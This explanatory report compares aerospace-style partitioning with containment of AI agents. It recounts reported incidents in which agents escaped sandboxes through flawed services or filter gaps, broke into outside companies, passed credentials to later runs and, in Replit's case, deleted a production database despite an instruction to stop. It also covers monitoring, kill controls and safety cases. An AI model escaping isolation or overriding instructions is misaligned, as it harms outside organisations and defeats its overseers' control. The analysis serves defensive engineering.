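In the third arrangement, the agent adds one line to the build configuration to make the reports start faster. That line might load the plugin into the payments process again or run it under the payments account. Either would remove the boundary that justified the light tier, in the same change that relied on it. The whole pull request needs strict review, for the same reason that a group of items under IEC 62304 takes the highest class of any item in it.

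The agent could instead submit the two edits separately. A payments engineer would review the build configuration edit, and the shop would repeat its boundary tests after merging it. If the tests passed, the plugin edit could get the light review.

Existing classifiers might get the first arrangement wrong. Vercel's reads a pull request's title, description and changed lines, which may not mention that a report plugin shares a process with payments, so it could reasonably label the edit a formatting change. A map of which code calls which, like the one GitLab plans to use, would help but might still miss a shared arithmetic setting. The shop therefore needs a record of where each component runs and what it can reach, and its review rules should use both that record and the text of the change to set the tier.

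## What tests and incidents show about isolating AI agents

The online shop in the last example would test its boundary by attempting a forbidden change to a payment. But an AI agent may try something that the engineer who designed the test did not think of. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems from environments that were supposed to have no internet access.

These agents were in evaluations and training runs, not writing changes for ordinary code review. In most cases their task was to break into a practice target, and the companies had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. The incidents also concern the sandbox around a working agent, not the limits placed on code after a company installs it. But they show what a capable agent may do when isolation prevents it from completing its task.

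### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an AI model can find and exploit security flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI used it to evaluate several models, mainly an internal research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also evaluated.

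Each agent worked in a container without direct internet access. A shared service inside OpenAI's research network supplied the software packages they needed. Agents used previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet, where they looked for solutions to their tasks. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have some. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems, ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also took control of parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

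OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May, agents began leaving each other notes in the package service, and some used it to reach the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier.

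Under DO-178C, the package service was part of the isolation mechanism, because a fault in it could connect every container to the internet. It therefore needed as much assurance as the containers. The notes also breached noninterference, because they let agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchange tools and passwords through the service.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. The public account of the earlier warnings is therefore based mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

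### A connection left open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The resulting paper, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into an outside organisation's real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

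Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not a failure rate for sandboxes, because nobody designed the runs to test containment and Anthropic does not report how many models tried to get out. The six runs also shared a cause. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had left some machines connected to the internet. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures, including a similar one from OpenAI, to the same underlying issue.

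The models reached real systems without having to defeat any isolation. They had instructions to break into a fictional target and, according to the prompt, were in a simulation without internet access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name and obtained several hundred rows of its data. The model eventually recognised that the company was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It had considered that the internet might be real, then convinced itself that it was not. The third model, a newer research version, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

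Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of its models. It thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. A clearer prompt would not have closed the connection. Engineers could have found the mistake by trying to reach an outside address from the test machines before the evaluation began.

### The September training run

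By September, OpenAI had strengthened its isolation and monitoring. Its August changes included tighter network restrictions and a pause for workloads until their environments met the new standard, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The strictest controls applied to the most capable models.

On 20 September, a model in training got past a network filter. Its task was to find information about the writer of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent's search tool returned unrelated results and that its requests to other search engines failed. It then tried to contact a public chatbot, but the network proxy blocked the request. The agent then found a gap in the filtering, sent the chatbot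 a test question to confirm that it was answering, and sent it 18 more questions.

OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were expected to pause a run if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

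OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

| | OpenAI, July | Anthropic, from April | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Security evaluation | Security evaluations in a supplier's environments | Training on a search task |
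| What failed | A shared service with unknown flaws | Configuration that left a connection open | A network filter with a gap |
| How the company found out | An alert on 19 July, after the break-in | A review of old records in July | An alert within 15 minutes |
| Effect outside the company | Break-in at Hugging Face and use of other outside accounts | Break-ins at three organisations | Questions to a public chatbot |

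### Agents that already have access

An agent with access to live systems can do serious harm without getting past any boundary. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

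The instruction to stop was only text that the agent could disregard. If the agent had worked on a separate development database, without credentials for the real one, the same command would have destroyed only test data. Partitioning prevents this kind of harm well, because the agent used access it already had and did not need to find a weakness in any isolation.

Companies sometimes give agents wide access on purpose. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that models used internally at OpenAI can reach the wider internet and the company's code and internal infrastructure. For internal use, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. In one test, it replayed a small set of internal sessions in which a model had taken unwanted actions. Its new safeguards caught considerably more of those actions than before, and the company judged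 the ones they missed to be low in severity.

### Accidental faults and active search

Engineers usually justify a partition by showing that it protects against accidental faults. Unlike such faults, an agent can search for the weakest points in the protection, using the result of one attempt to choose the next.

Suppose a boundary has 10,000 possible routes through it and only one is open. A faulty program that takes a route at random once a day would need about 27 years, on average, to hit the open one. An agent that tries a new route every minute would try them all within a week. At the same rate, 100 agents that divided the routes and shared their results would need at most 100 minutes.

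Agents can also break the assumption of independent failures on which Rushby's account of certification depends. In July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them where agents in later evaluations could use them, so a weakness found by one agent could affect many runs.

The agents searched hardest when they could not do the task as intended. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks were 22% of the evaluation, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. A task from this group was therefore

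(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the exchange.

Training can make an agent better at this kind of search, whereas a maintenance program in an aircraft does not get better at reaching the flight controls' memory each time it fails. Some of OpenAI's training tasks were impossible to complete with the tools provided, and agents were rewarded for completing them by other means. OpenAI later found that such probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

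An agent can search this way without malice. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was finding out, with some caution, what it could do. The agent's motives matter less to the designer of a boundary than whether it tries again after the first refusal.

When an agent writes a code change, the risk that it will search for a way around its isolation exists mainly while it is working. Once the shop installs the report plugin, the plugin is an ordinary program, and a rounding mistake in it will not make it search for gaps in the database's permissions. But if the agent cannot produce a requested report with read-only access, it might write code that bypasses the restriction or edit the configuration that imposes it. The malicious package in Anthropic's evaluation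 also did its damage on other people's computers, after it had left the agent's environment. A reviewer who expects only accidental faults in agent-written code could miss a deliberate workaround.

### What well-configured isolation still does

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a company that sells development environments, argues instead that many sandboxes are badly built and that the July incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one.

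The Anthropic incidents support this argument, since a closed connection would have kept those models away from real companies. The July incident supports it only in part. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credentials for the package service, which was a poor configuration. But agents also used flaws nobody knew about, which a check of the settings would not have revealed.

The controls also stopped many attempts. An agent's first recorded attempt to reach the internet through the package service, on 8 May, failed. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked another agent's request before that agent found a way round them. In September, the proxy blocked the agent's direct request to the chatbot. If an ordinary programming error had caused any of these requests, blocking it would probably have been enough. Isolation that is good enough for programming errors can therefore be too weak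 for an agent that keeps trying.

The TechRadar article describes a draft scheme for grading sandboxes, published in March 2026. The scheme has seven layers, including limits on files, networks and credentials, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. A layer scores 1 if the program inside the sandbox can ignore it, and 3 if the operating-system kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it once it is in place. These scores would help a buyer compare designs, but a high score is not evidence that a particular boundary holds. In July, agents also escaped from a container that depended on the kernel.

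Other safeguards can make an agent less likely to attack its sandbox. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often models compromise infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the same instructions and surrounding software as the versions customers use. If a company's agents ran 10,000 tasks a day and attacked the sandbox in one task out of 1,000, a hundredfold reduction would cut the attacks from 10 a day to one every 10 days, but the sandbox would be no better at stopping those that remained.

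### Safety cases for containment

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Holloway and Graydon's assurance case is a similar argument for software developed to DO-178C. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

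The guidelines cover alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not cover a coding agent working in a customer's repository. They also set out who must review the argument, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn. The table compares them with a partitioning analysis.

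| Partitioning analysis | OpenAI's guidelines |
|---|---|
| List everything that the partitions share | Test every service that the model could touch during training |
| Name a protection against each fault | Harden the sandbox and the infrastructure that hosts it, in several layers |
| Verify that each protection works | Have versions of the model in training attack the system repeatedly, and close the gaps they find |
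| Record the results and any discrepancies | Keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter |
| Reassess when the hardware, configuration or software changes | Pause the affected runs when a new flaw undermines the argument |
| Satisfy the certification authority | Answer a colleague's dissenting report, then get past senior leaders who each have a veto |

Like a partitioning analysis, a safety case depends on a complete list of what is shared. The September run already had a safety case. OpenAI said it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model could reach the internet because the network filter had a gap. Monitoring detected this but did not stop the run. OpenAI has since added blocking controls at two independent layers. If each layer had a 1% chance of failing, both would fail together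 once in 10,000 times, but only if no single weakness could defeat both.

The evidence also goes out of date in a new way, because an unchanged sandbox can become unsafe when a more capable model is inside it. If 300 independent escape attempts by the current model all fail, the chance that its next attempt succeeds is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, but that figure does not apply to the model's successor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes continuous tests in which teams of the company's strongest models try to escape or reach the live internet.

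That post also concludes from the July incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI therefore counts monitoring as part of its protection, whereas under DO-178C the partition itself must prevent interference. Monitoring helps only if someone can act before the harm is done. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the break-in if staff had stopped the run, which they had not done after the June alert. But an agent with access to a production database could delete it long before an alert that took 30 minutes to arrive.

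OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家. During the September incident, the control would have helped only after staff decided to use it. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubted whether the guidelines would be enough but thought that full adoption would greatly improve on current practice.

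The largest remaining difference from aviation is that OpenAI's reviewers work for the company whose training run they can stop, while an aircraft manufacturer cannot get its software approved until an outside authority accepts the evidence. OpenAI's guidelines do also give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's leaders had suggested requiring AI companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal left open how the thresholds would be enforced and what part governments might play.
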